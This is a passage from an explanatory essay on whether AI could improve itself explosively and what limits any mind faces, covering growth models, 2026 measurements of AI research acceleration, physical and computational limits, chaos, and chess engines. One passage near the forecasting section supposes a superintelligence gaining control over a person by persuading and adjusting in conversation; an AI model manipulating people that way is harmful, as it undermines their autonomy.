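where k sets the initial speed and r describes how strongly the rate responds to ability. If r is 1, doubling A doubles the rate, which matches Chalmers's thesis. If r is 0.5, doubling A raises the rate by only about 41%. The table starts each case with an ability of 1 and an initial rate of 10% a year.

| | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability after 10 years | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
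| Ability after 19 years | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| Time to reach an ability of 1,000 | 612 years | 69 years | 19.4 years |

When r is 0.5, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before. When r is 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes about seven years. When r is 1.5, each doubling takes 71% as long as the last, so infinitely many of them would fit into 20 years. No real quantity can become infinite, so the equation must stop being accurate before then.

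Researchers have to find r by measuring how the pace of progress changes as AI systems improve, because it can't be worked out from the concept of intelligence alone. They first have to choose a scale for that improvement, since renumbering the scale can change r. One common choice is effective compute, which counts a better training method as extra computing power.

The value of r determines how fast ability grows, but it doesn't set a ceiling. All three systems in the table reach 1,000, and all would eventually pass any other level if the equation stayed accurate. A ceiling can be added by multiplying the rate by (1 − A/M), where M is the highest possible ability. When r is 1, the initial growth rate is then 9.99% a year if M is 1,000 and 9.99999% if M is a million, a difference too small for any measurement made at the start to detect. An explosion could also end soon after it began, if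 M were only slightly above the level where it started.

### When ideas get harder to find

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the kind of growth Good expected is unlikely to last long. One of his reasons is that good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. He cites economists who found that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s.

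The industry hired those researchers, however, so chip density kept doubling and rose more than a millionfold over the same four decades. If the number of researchers had grown as fast as chip density, it would have far outpaced the growing difficulty of each doubling. Human researchers don't multiply as their technology improves, but AI researchers might, since halving the computing power a model needs would let twice as many copies run on the same chips.

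The growth model can include both effects. Suppose that the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to A, and that the extra labour multiplies the yearly percentage gain by A^λ. Suppose also that harder problems divide it by A^β. Then

r = 1 + λ − β

so r is above 1 when extra researchers help more than harder ideas hurt. Thorstad has good evidence that β is above zero, but his conclusion requires β to be at least as large as λ. The chip figures suggest the reverse for chips, though they don't show how hard it will be to improve AI, and chipmakers also relied on ever more expensive factories.

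Thorstad adds that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear gains in performance at tasks such as chess. The gains in chess look linear partly because they are measured in Elo points. Every 400 points multiply a player's odds of winning by ten, so linear growth in rating is exponential growth in the odds.

### When something else is the bottleneck

Thorstad's other main objection is that a process can go no faster than its slowest essential part allows. If training runs take up a fifth of a research project's time, the project could go at most five times as fast, even if AI made everything else instantaneous.

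A less rigid assumption is that researchers can partly make up for scarce computing power by choosing and designing their experiments more carefully. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

With a fixed amount of compute, ten times the labour makes progress about 3.5 times as fast, and a hundred times the labour makes it about 12.6 times as fast. The returns diminish but never reach a maximum. The two assumptions give similar results for small increases in labour but very different results for large increases, which AI researchers have little experience of.

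Both objections mainly concern speed. Given enough time, a laboratory that could never work more than five times as fast as today's might still build a mind far more intelligent than any person. Bottlenecks would stop it permanently only if some essential part could never improve.

### Whether intelligence depends on its surroundings

The AI researcher François Chollet makes a more fundamental objection in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). He thinks it is a mistake to treat intelligence as something inside a brain that an engineer could increase. He suggests that a newborn human brain placed in an octopus's body on the sea floor would probably not survive for more than a few days. People's intelligence depends on their bodies, their upbringing and the tools and knowledge that others have left them.

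On this view, a better AI brain would soon be limited by its surroundings. Chollet argues that no person has designed a mind more intelligent than their own, and that civilizations, not individual brains, create technology. Civilization already improves itself, since scientists use science to build better instruments. Yet he thinks scientific progress has been roughly linear despite exponential growth in the number of scientists and their spending.

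Chollet is right that a clever machine with no data, tools or experiments would achieve little. But surroundings don't explain everything, since chimpanzees raised in human homes have the same books and tools around them as the children do and never learn to do physics. AI systems also have much richer surroundings than the isolated brain Chollet describes. They learn from an enormous amount of human writing, use software, and run experiments on a company's computers. A company running thousands of copies of a model that share their results is more like a small civilization than a single person.

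His point about science is harder to answer, because it describes a feedback loop that already exists and hasn't led to runaway progress. But discoveries in physics did not directly create more physicists, who each still took about 25 years to raise and educate. AI research can shorten that part of the loop, so the feedback may be stronger than the history of science suggests. That history is still a reason to measure the effect before assuming it is large.

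### How much research AI systems can do

By late 2026 AI companies were publishing such measurements. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) summarises figures that OpenAI released in November. In October, agents working without human intervention completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%.

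EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that, between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so some of the improvement could come from better delegation.

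The amount of work agents do is a poor guide to how much faster research goes. In October, OpenAI's agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays each day for every researcher, according to The Rundown AI, but in interviews researchers criticised the agents' judgement. They said people came up with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra, but that OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce important insights for GPT-6.2 Astra, the model's successor.

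In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team to keep the best agents. If a team's output is proportional to its size, the agents make the remaining 60% about as productive as the whole team would be without them. That is a gain of roughly two thirds per person, much less than you might expect from the hours the agents work.

Counts of computer code have the same problem. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each of the company's engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026) calculated what the figure would imply if the code were as good as before and researchers still had to spend time on other work. In all his models, a researcher's output more than doubled. Some of his colleagues at METR, a group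 that evaluates AI systems, disagree.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks up to late October 2026, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test results, computing power and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

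The main evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks. Its scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic's unreleased models helped to raise an earlier estimate of about 1.7.

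METR guessed that AI assistance was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration in Anthropic's AI R&D by October 2026. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Even doubling the pace of progress would require much more than double the research labour. Cotra (2026) works this out step by step in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

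- *From overall progress to software.* Models improve because companies use more computing power to train them and because researchers find better methods. If the growth in computing power stays the same, better methods have to arrive perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.
- *From software to labour.* Finding better methods takes both researchers and experiments. If the two matter equally, making discoveries three times as fast with the same compute takes nine times the labour. Her range is four to nine.
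- *Allowing for harder ideas.* Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months the required increase might be about tenfold.

This agrees with informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who estimate their own speed-up at about twelvefold. That is much higher than the two-thirds gain that the OpenAI survey implies, though that survey concerns another company and a hypothetical trade. If Cotra is right, even a tenfold increase in research labour only doubles the pace of progress.

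Tadepalli thinks METR gives AI too much credit for the acceleration. If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company would have had good reason to give them more computing power for experiments too. Counting that extra compute separately brings AI's share below 50%. This suggests that the loop would slow down if the supply of chips failed to keep up. The feedback may still be strong, though, since better AI may have been why the compute was worth buying.

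The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a different explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. Anthropic's models sped up similarly in late 2025, and the company may only have been catching up by adopting a method OpenAI already used. METR accepts that causes other than AI assistance probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. It thinks they matter less now, but outsiders can't see its reasons.

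### Google DeepMind and the choice of experiments

By contrast, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment in its organisation.

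In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, whom The News International calls Google DeepMind's chief, said that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. This may be consistent with the October finding, since AI might help a company release models more often without making ability rise faster from year to year, and a month had passed between the two statements. But the October finding deserves more weight until Google DeepMind publishes new measurements, because it came from an index rather than an executive's judgement.

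If computing power is the bottleneck, AI systems' skill at choosing experiments matters. *TastyBench* describes this skill as a multiplier on compute, because a researcher who picks the right experiment learns more from the same number of chips. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested it on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran them. Compared with the best attempt on each task among 24 human experts, Claude was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute. That efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

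Under Greenblatt's formula, making all of a laboratory's research compute 2.3 times as effective would speed up software progress by about 45%. The real gain would probably be smaller, since eight test tasks leave out much of what researchers do, including choosing which problems to work on. Still, the result weakens the idea that scarce compute will keep better AI from speeding up progress, because a better researcher can get more out of the same chips.

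None of these results gives a value for r. If r is above 1, each doubling of ability should take less time than the one before, even if a company's computing power grows no faster than it did. A laboratory that doubles its pace once and then continues steadily has had a single improvement in method, which is how nostalgebraist reads the record at both OpenAI and Anthropic. Epoch AI has tried to tell these two patterns apart by fitting several curves to past scores, including a straight line and one that keeps accelerating, and checking how well each predicts scores left out of the fit.

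## Limits that bind every mind, however intelligent

Physics and mathematics might show where AI improvement would have to end, because some of their limits apply to any machine, whatever it computes. Curves fitted to past scores can't show this, though they may show whether the improvement is accelerating. The closer a limit is to what people can already do, the less room it leaves for a superintelligence to outstrip them. A limit far enough beyond human ability would have no practical effect.

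### The energy cost of erasing a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer calculated the least energy a computer can use to erase one bit of information. Erasing a bit means setting it to 0 whether it was a 0 or a 1 before, so two possible states become one. The computer becomes more orderly, and by the second law of thermodynamics its surroundings must become at least as much more disorderly, which they do by taking up heat. The minimum is

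E = kT ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At body temperature, 310 K, E is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A human brain uses about 20 joules a second, so at Landauer's minimum it could afford

20 ÷ (2.97 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 6.7 × 10²¹ erasures per second

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith concluded in a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy that a computer doing 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second could probably match the brain, given the right software. He thought the true figure could be a hundred times higher or lower. Combining two 32-bit numbers into one discards 32 bits, so 10¹⁵ operations per second would erase about 3.2 × 10¹⁶ bits per second. Landauer's limit allows about 200,000 times as many erasures on the same power, or about 2,000 times as many at the top of Carlsmith's range. Cannell and DaemonicSigil disagree about how close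 engineers could ever get to the limit.

The limit can also be lowered or avoided. A computer in deep space, at about 3 K, would need only a hundredth as much energy for each erasure as one at room temperature. In 1973 Landauer's colleague Charles Bennett showed that a computer can in principle do any calculation without erasing anything, by recording each step and later running the steps backwards to clear the record. A machine can also use more power than a brain does.

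The limits on matter itself are much further away. In 1962 the mathematician Hans Bremermann divided the energy in a kilogram of matter, mc², by Planck's constant from quantum theory, and concluded that a kilogram can process at most about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits a second. In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd started from how quickly any physical system can change into a clearly different state, and calculated a limit of 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. To reach that speed, his imaginary one-kilogram laptop would have to turn all its mass into energy, and its interior would be at about a billion degrees.

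Lloyd's figure is more than 10³⁵ times Carlsmith's estimate for the brain. A machine could do a trillion trillion times as much computing as a person and still use less than a billionth of what Lloyd's limit allows.

Such distant limits do rule out some methods. A modern cipher with a 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible keys. If Lloyd's laptop tried one key per operation, it would need about 7 quintillion years, roughly 500 million times the age of the universe. So no mind will break the cipher by trying every key on a machine that size. But if someone found a weakness that cut the list to 2⁶⁰ keys, an ordinary data centre could try them all. Physics limits how many operations a mind can do, but a more intelligent mind may need far fewer.

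### Questions no program can settle

Some tasks are mathematically impossible for any machine, however powerful. In 1936 Turing proved that no program can correctly predict, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever.

Suppose someone had such a program, called Checker. A programmer could use it to write another program, Contrary, which reads the text of any program and runs Checker to predict whether that program would stop if given its own text. Contrary then runs forever if Checker predicts that the program would stop, and stops if Checker predicts that it would run forever. When Contrary is given its own text, it does the opposite of what Checker predicts, so Checker is wrong about at least one program.

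Whether a computer program will ever stop is an undecidable problem, meaning that no single method gives the right answer for every program. Particular cases can still be settled. For example, we know that a program searching for counterexamples to Fermat's Last Theorem will never stop, because Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in the 1990s. A superintelligence could settle far more cases than people can, but it could not settle them all.

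The busy beaver problem gives some idea of how far a mind could surpass people before reaching such a limit. The problem is to find the largest number of steps that a simple Turing machine with a given number of states can take before stopping. The answer is 6 for two states, 21 for three and 107 for four. In 2024 an online group, many of them amateurs, proved that it is 47,176,870 for five. Mathematicians have proved that the answer for 745 states cannot be derived from the standard axioms of mathematics, if those axioms are consistent. A mind that relies on them must therefore get stuck at some number of states from 6 to 745. With stronger axioms it could get further, but it would still get stuck eventually.

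### Problems that are hard to solve and easy to check

Many problems have a method that always works but takes too long. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) gives the example of Sudoku, which can be painstaking to solve but takes seconds to check. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow imagines a boss asking an employee to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A computer can immediately check all 44,850 pairs in a proposed group. But with three billion users there are more than 10²²⁰⁰ possible groups, and nobody knows a method much faster than trying them all.

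Computer scientists call a problem NP-hard if a fast method for it would provide fast methods for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. "Fast" means that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Fortnow's problem is NP-hard, and so is finding the shortest route through a list of cities. The P versus NP question is whether fast methods exist for these problems. Most experts think they don't, and if they are right, no superintelligence will find one.

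However, NP-hardness concerns the worst case. In 2006 researchers found a route through 85,900 points on a computer chip and proved it was the shortest, although the number of possible routes has more than 386,000 digits. Fortnow accepts that even if P and NP are different, programs may work well on the problems people care about. For example, a delivery company can use a program that finds good routes through its own city, even if the program would fail on a map designed to defeat it.

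The opposite mismatch is also possible. Basu and Sabin point out that someone could prove that fast methods exist without supplying a method fast enough to use.

### Limits proved and refuted in 2026

AI models settled several of the field's main conjectures about limits in the autumn of 2026. On 6 October OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, stated it simply for a talk advertised in Aaronson's *More podcasts, conversations, talks* (2026). Given a long list of equations, each specifying the difference between two unknown times on a clock with very many hours, it is NP-hard to find times that satisfy just 1% of the equations, even if some choice of times satisfies 99%.

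This result limits performance on many more practical tasks. Suppose an organiser wants to divide a crowd into two teams so that as many pairs of rivals as possible are on opposite sides. In 1995 Michel Goemans and David Williamson published a fast method that always separates at least 87.8% as many pairs as the best possible division would. OpenAI's proofs imply that guaranteeing 88% is NP-hard. If P and NP are different, no mind can have a fast method with a noticeably better guarantee, so people reached the limit on this task in 1995. A better mind might still find a better division of a particular crowd.

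Multiplying two square tables of numbers, called matrices, is another task with a known limit on speed. The method taught in school takes about n³ steps for tables with n rows. Mathematicians spent decades lowering the exponent from 3 to about 2.37. According to Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026), OpenAI reached 2.25 in October and proved in November that no method built from ordinary arithmetic steps can do better. For tables with 10,000 rows, ignoring constant factors, that reduces the number of steps from about three billion to one billion. The limit was quite close to what mathematicians had already achieved, and it left less room for improvement than many experts had expected. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that the exponent would turn out to be 2.

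Other limits that people had believed in turned out not to exist. One way to find out whether a formula with n true-or-false variables can be made true is to try all 2ⁿ settings. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that every method takes exponential time in the worst case. In late October OpenAI refuted it, and so did Anthropic in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026).

This makes no practical difference. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm stops trying every setting and starts to save time only when the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than the roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms in the observable universe.

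Even a proved limit can leave enormous room for improvement. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that VP and VNP are different, which answers an arithmetic relative of the P versus NP question. It follows that no fast arithmetic recipe exists for a quantity called the permanent of a matrix. By the figures in Aaronson's *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the best known recipe for a matrix with 1,000 rows takes about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, or 10³⁰¹. If the unknown constant in Anthropic's proof is 1, the proof rules out only recipes with fewer than about half a million steps. A superintelligence might find a recipe with a step count anywhere between those two numbers.

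P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026. Fortnow doesn't expect a person or a machine to prove it in his lifetime, because a proof would have to show that every efficient algorithm fails, including every possible setting of a neural network. A reader replied below his post that AI might soon do centuries of mathematics in months, and that the Kepler conjecture about packing spheres must once have looked equally hopeless, since proving it meant ruling out every possible denser arrangement. Aaronson is 96% confident that P and NP are different. He lowered his confidence from 97% to 95% when the Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted, then raised it by a point after the November proofs.

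### How far ahead anyone can forecast

Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an essay for AI Impacts, that a superintelligence's advantage over people must be small for some predictions. They imagine a mind with unlimited intelligence, memory and computing power that still has to obey the laws of physics, so whatever it can't do, no lesser mind can do either.

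Their argument relies on chaos. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If a forecaster's first measurement is wrong by δ, and the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches Δ, it remains useful for a time

T = (1/λ) × ln(Δ/δ)

where λ is the rate at which errors grow. Suppose that errors double every day and that the forecast fails when the error is 1,000 times its original size. Then λ is 0.69 per day and T is about 10 days. Because of the logarithm, measuring a thousand times more accurately adds only another 10 days. If errors instead grew in proportion to time, the same improvement would make the forecast last a thousand times longer.

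| Accuracy of the first measurement | Errors double daily | Errors grow in proportion to time |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 days | 10 days |
| 1,000 times better | 20 days | 27 years |
| 1,000,000 times better | 30 days | 27,000 years |

Weather forecasts have about this range. Heninger and Johnson note that after about 10 days, computer simulations do worse than looking up the usual weather for that time of year. Better measurements would probably extend forecasts by less than the formula suggests, because errors in small features such as thunderstorms grow within hours and spread to the larger pattern. Meteorologists commonly put the limit for day-to-day forecasts at around two weeks. If they are right, a superintelligence could extend today's computer forecasts by only a few days.

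AI Impacts' essay on pinball applies the same reasoning to a ball bouncing between three round obstacles. Because the obstacles are curved, a ball that hits slightly to one side of the expected spot leaves at a different angle and misses the next expected spot by more. If each obstacle has a radius of 2.5 centimetres and the ball travels 10 centimetres between bounces, each bounce makes the error about ten times larger. An error of a tenth of a millimetre grows to about 9 centimetres after three bounces, and nobody can then predict which obstacle the ball will hit next. Measuring a thousand times more accurately would extend the prediction by three bounces, and measuring to the width of an atom would extend it by another three, to nine in all. Quantum uncertainty prevents anyone from predicting much further.

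A chaotic system can still have predictable features. Climate scientists can say that July will be warmer than January in Paris without forecasting any particular day. Heninger and Johnson agree that a superintelligence might find such patterns that people have missed. But they warn that in some chaotic systems the averages also change unpredictably.

A mind can also control a system without predicting it far ahead. A pinball player with flippers can correct the ball's path each time it comes down. Chaos can even help, because small pushes have large effects. In the 1980s NASA engineers used chaotic motion under the gravity of the Earth and Moon to send an old spacecraft to a comet with very little fuel. A mind that can frequently observe and act therefore needs much less foresight than one that must plan everything in advance.

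This matters for Heninger and Johnson's most striking example, the human brain. Single nerve cells and small networks of them can behave chaotically, though nobody knows how far this is true of a whole brain. Heninger and Johnson think chaos probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour impossible to predict, which would make it harder for a superintelligence to gain precise, long-term control over a person. Their argument is reasonable for a plan fixed months ahead. But a persuasive salesman doesn't know what a customer will say in ten minutes either, and succeeds by listening and adjusting. If a superintelligence could keep talking to someone, chaos in that person's brain would protect them less.

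They also suggest that chaos could make it much harder, or even impossible, to simulate a brain on an ordinary computer. If what a nerve cell does depends on tiny events inside it, a simple model won't be good enough, and the simulation might have to include individual proteins or even atoms. That would be a serious obstacle to Bostrom's fast brain emulation, but it would not prevent engineers from building a superintelligence of another design.

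### What more intelligence adds

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, examines the limits of intelligence using the economic idea of marginal returns, the benefit of having a little more of something. For example, an air force with more pilots than planes gains little from another pilot. Amodei asks how much being more intelligent helps with a task, and what else runs short once there is plenty of intelligence.

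He imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running as millions of copies that each work 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He lists five things that could hold it back:

- *The speed of the outside world.* Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- *A shortage of data.* Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
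- *Complexity.* Even a very powerful AI could predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead than people can now.
- *Human constraints.* Laws, habits and institutions slow down the use of new technology, and a well-behaved AI would respect at least some of them.
- *Physical laws.* Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing information takes energy.

Suppose that developing a treatment takes eight six-month experiments in a row, and that the researchers spend three months thinking between one experiment and the next. The whole project takes 69 months. A mind that needed no time to think would still take 48 months, only about 30% less.

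But a better mind might need fewer experiments. If it could learn enough from three well-chosen ones, the project would take 18 months. Amodei thinks ideas are often scarcer than data in biology. Scientists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial defence system behind the gene-editing method CRISPR, but it took another 25 years for anyone to realise they could use it to edit genes. He believes that with many more talented researchers, discoveries this important could come at least ten times as often.

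Intelligence can reduce the number of experiments needed only so far. Suppose one chemical out of a million cures a disease, all are equally likely, and a researcher can test any mixture of them to find out whether it contains the cure. Testing the chemicals one at a time would take about 500,000 tests on average. Testing half of the remaining chemicals together each time would take only 20, because 2²⁰ is just over a million. No mind could reliably find the cure in fewer tests, since each test has only two possible results. A more intelligent mind could need fewer than 20 only by using what it already knew to rule out some of the chemicals first. The amount of unused information in existing data is therefore very important, and nobody has measured it.

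Several of the obstacles Amodei describes could also shrink over time. An AI might design laboratory tests that replace slow experiments on animals, help to build a larger particle accelerator, or improve how hospitals run clinical trials. Amodei expects these bottlenecks to limit intelligence at first, but he thinks it will gradually find ways round most of them, though not round the laws of physics. His tenfold estimate is for AI somewhat better than the best human scientists, so it can't be used to judge what a mind far beyond them would achieve.

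### The best program for a fixed amount of computing

Christiano suggests a limit on minds themselves in *Is (Artificial) Intelligence Unbounded?*, a partial transcript of an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. If a machine can perform only a fixed number of operations, such as 10⁴⁰, it can run only finitely many programs. Once someone has defined "best", one of those programs must be the best, or several must tie for best.

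When a program is allowed only a few steps, people can find the best one. For example, suppose a program must sort five playing cards by comparing two at a time. The cards can be in 120 orders, but six comparisons have at most 64 possible sets of results, which are too few to tell the orders apart, so any such program sometimes needs a seventh. People know a method that never needs more than seven, and no superintelligence will find one with a lower maximum.

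With 10⁴⁰ operations, there are far too many programs to search. We know a best one exists, but not what it could do or how it would compare with a person. Christiano also thinks there is an ideal way to act for any goal, even with unlimited computing. But he expects that working it out would involve something like simulating every universe the machine might be in, as AIXI in effect does, and no physical machine could finish that.

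### Bounding a mind, a task or the gap

Lloyd's limit bounds how much thinking a machine can do, and Christiano's best program bounds how well it can use a given amount of thinking. Neither gives us a limit on how far the machine could outstrip people at medicine, because nobody knows how much medical progress 10⁴⁰ operations would produce.

The task ceiling is the best performance that any mind, however intelligent, could reach on a task. People have already reached it in noughts and crosses.

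To bound the gap between people and a superintelligence on a task, we need to know how well people do and the best performance possible, measured on the same scale. If people can forecast the weather 10 days ahead and the limit for any forecaster is 14, the gap is at most four days, however the superintelligence makes its forecasts. The strong claim that people cannot usefully bound the gap is therefore false for tasks like this.

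A gap that is small on one scale can be large on another. If a doctor reads 98% of scans correctly, no machine can beat her by more than two percentage points. But a machine that read 99.998% correctly would make only a thousandth as many mistakes.

A limit on one task also doesn't prevent a mind from reaching the same goal another way. A farmer might want a 30-day weather forecast to save the harvest. Such a forecast is probably impossible, but a crop that survives storms would work just as well. Nobody has proved a useful limit on how good crops, medicines or theories in physics could be.

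## How far existing AI systems have gone beyond people

Where nobody has proved a limit on how well a task can be done, machines that have already passed people at it give some evidence of how much room there was above human performance. If a program overtakes the human champions and soon stops improving, the champions may have been close to the limit, but if it keeps pulling away, they weren't. Games have the best records because every game has a definite result and the strongest programs play each other every year.

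### Chess ratings and draws

Magnus Carlsen led the world chess rankings in December 2026 with an Elo rating of 2804, according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026). Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura were 12 points behind him. The human record is 2882.

Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* reports that the chess program Stockfish has won the main computer championship twelve seasons in a row. Its lead over Carlsen depends on the rating list. *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List* gives Stockfish 18 a rating of 3804 in fast games. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, gives it 3829 and 4093 on two lists for versions of chess that shuffle the pieces on the back row. Carlsen should score about one point in 300 games against Stockfish if its lead is 1,000 points, and about one in 1,700 if its lead is 1,289.

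None of these leads is reliable, because the programs on the lists hardly ever play people, only one another, and so their ratings aren't calibrated against human ratings. Vinding cited estimates that put perfect play at about 3600, and Stockfish is above that on all three lists. Either the estimates were too low or the two rating scales no longer match. Only a long chain of games between people and programs could show which.

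Draws are a better sign of how close chess programs are to perfect play. Most experts believe that a game between two perfect players would end in a draw. Stockfish 18 and Leela Chess Zero, a free program that learned by playing against itself, drew 71% of 3,000 fast games. According to the African Chess Confederation, the best programs draw so often from ordinary positions that championship organisers start games from openings that already favour one side, and the programs take turns playing that side. Even then, Stockfish and Leela drew 43 of the 100 games in their 2025 final. Stockfish won 36 and lost 21, according to My TCEC Experience's *Season 28 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025). In the next final, Stockfish beat the program Reckless by 59 to 41, according to *TCEC S29 Superfinal* (2026). That score corresponds to a lead of about 63 rating points.

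A perfect player's rating may therefore be only slightly higher than these programs' ratings. If it won 10% of its games against Stockfish and drew the rest, it would score 55%, which corresponds to a rating only 35 points higher. But draws between programs can make them look closer to perfect than they are, because two programs with the same weakness won't exploit it in each other's play.

### Two ways to compare the same gaps

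A typical chess player has a rating of perhaps 1,000. That is roughly 1,800 points below Magnus Carlsen, who is roughly 1,000 points below the chess engine Stockfish. The gap between the typical player and Carlsen is therefore nearly twice the gap between Carlsen and Stockfish.

Converting the points into odds gives a very different answer. A lead of 1,800 points means odds of about 32,000 to 1, and a lead of 1,000 means about 316 to 1, so the gap among people looks a hundred times as large.

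Points suit a line like Yudkowsky's, which marks the village idiot and Einstein, better than odds do, because distances along a line add up and odds multiply. If Ben is a 10-to-1 favourite against Ann, and Carl is a 10-to-1 favourite against Ben, Carl should be a 100-to-1 favourite against Ann. Carl's lead over Ann is then ten times Ben's in odds but only twice Ben's in points, which matches two equal gaps placed end to end.

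Points don't show how much of Carlsen's lead comes from a lifetime of study, and they leave out most people, who don't play chess. They also understate differences near the top, where a better player mostly gets more draws. Odds exaggerate differences that hardly matter, since a player facing odds of 316 to 1 is already almost certain to lose.

### Giving away a rook

A handicap game measures the gap without relying on ratings from separate lists. The stronger side starts without one of its pieces, and the result shows whether its skill makes up for the loss.

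Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) says that for decades nobody doubted that a master with an extra rook could beat any computer in a slow game. It describes an event of odds games, in which the stronger side starts with a handicap such as a missing piece. The human players had 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds a move, while the chess program Leela moved at the speed of a five-minute game and played up to a dozen opponents at once. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman runs versions of Leela for odds games on his home computers.

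| Leela started without | Opponents | Time for each person | Leela's wins, draws and losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | The grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman | 15 minutes, plus 10 seconds a move | 14, 2, 2 |
| A rook | Players in Jerusalem, average rating 2166 | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 18, 8, 5 |
| A rook | Grandmasters from the world's top 50, average rating 2714 | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 39, 11, 9 |

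The Lenderman result comes from Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024). In a more extreme experiment, Leela gave up its queen in return for one of its opponent's knights, and Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong player who could finish 30 fast games with more wins than losses. Several grandmasters tried and failed before Jeffery Xiong won 20 to 14, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026).

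These results depend heavily on how long people have to think. With the same rook missing, Leela performed like a player rated 2909 in the fast games and 2321 in the slow ones. Kaufman estimates that in slow games Leela would be evenly matched with a player rated about 2400 when missing a rook, and about 2600 when missing a knight. If he is right, Carlsen with an extra knight should score about 76% against Leela. Leela's advantage over the best people in slow chess would then be worth less than a knight, though it would presumably do better with a faster computer and more time.

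A handicap also measures how well people avoid mistakes. When Leela played without a rook in Jerusalem, nobody beat it unless Stockfish rated their moves at least 97% accurate, and some people lost with 92%. Leela won by keeping the position so complicated that its opponents eventually made a mistake.

Winning at a handicap is a different skill from perfect play. If a perfect player starts without a rook, every move loses against a perfect opponent, so the player has no reason to prefer one move to another. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler observes that in handicap chess, finding the best moves matters much less than creating tension and maintaining it. So a program could play ordinary chess perfectly and still get much better at beating people when it starts at a handicap.

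### How many stones from perfect Go

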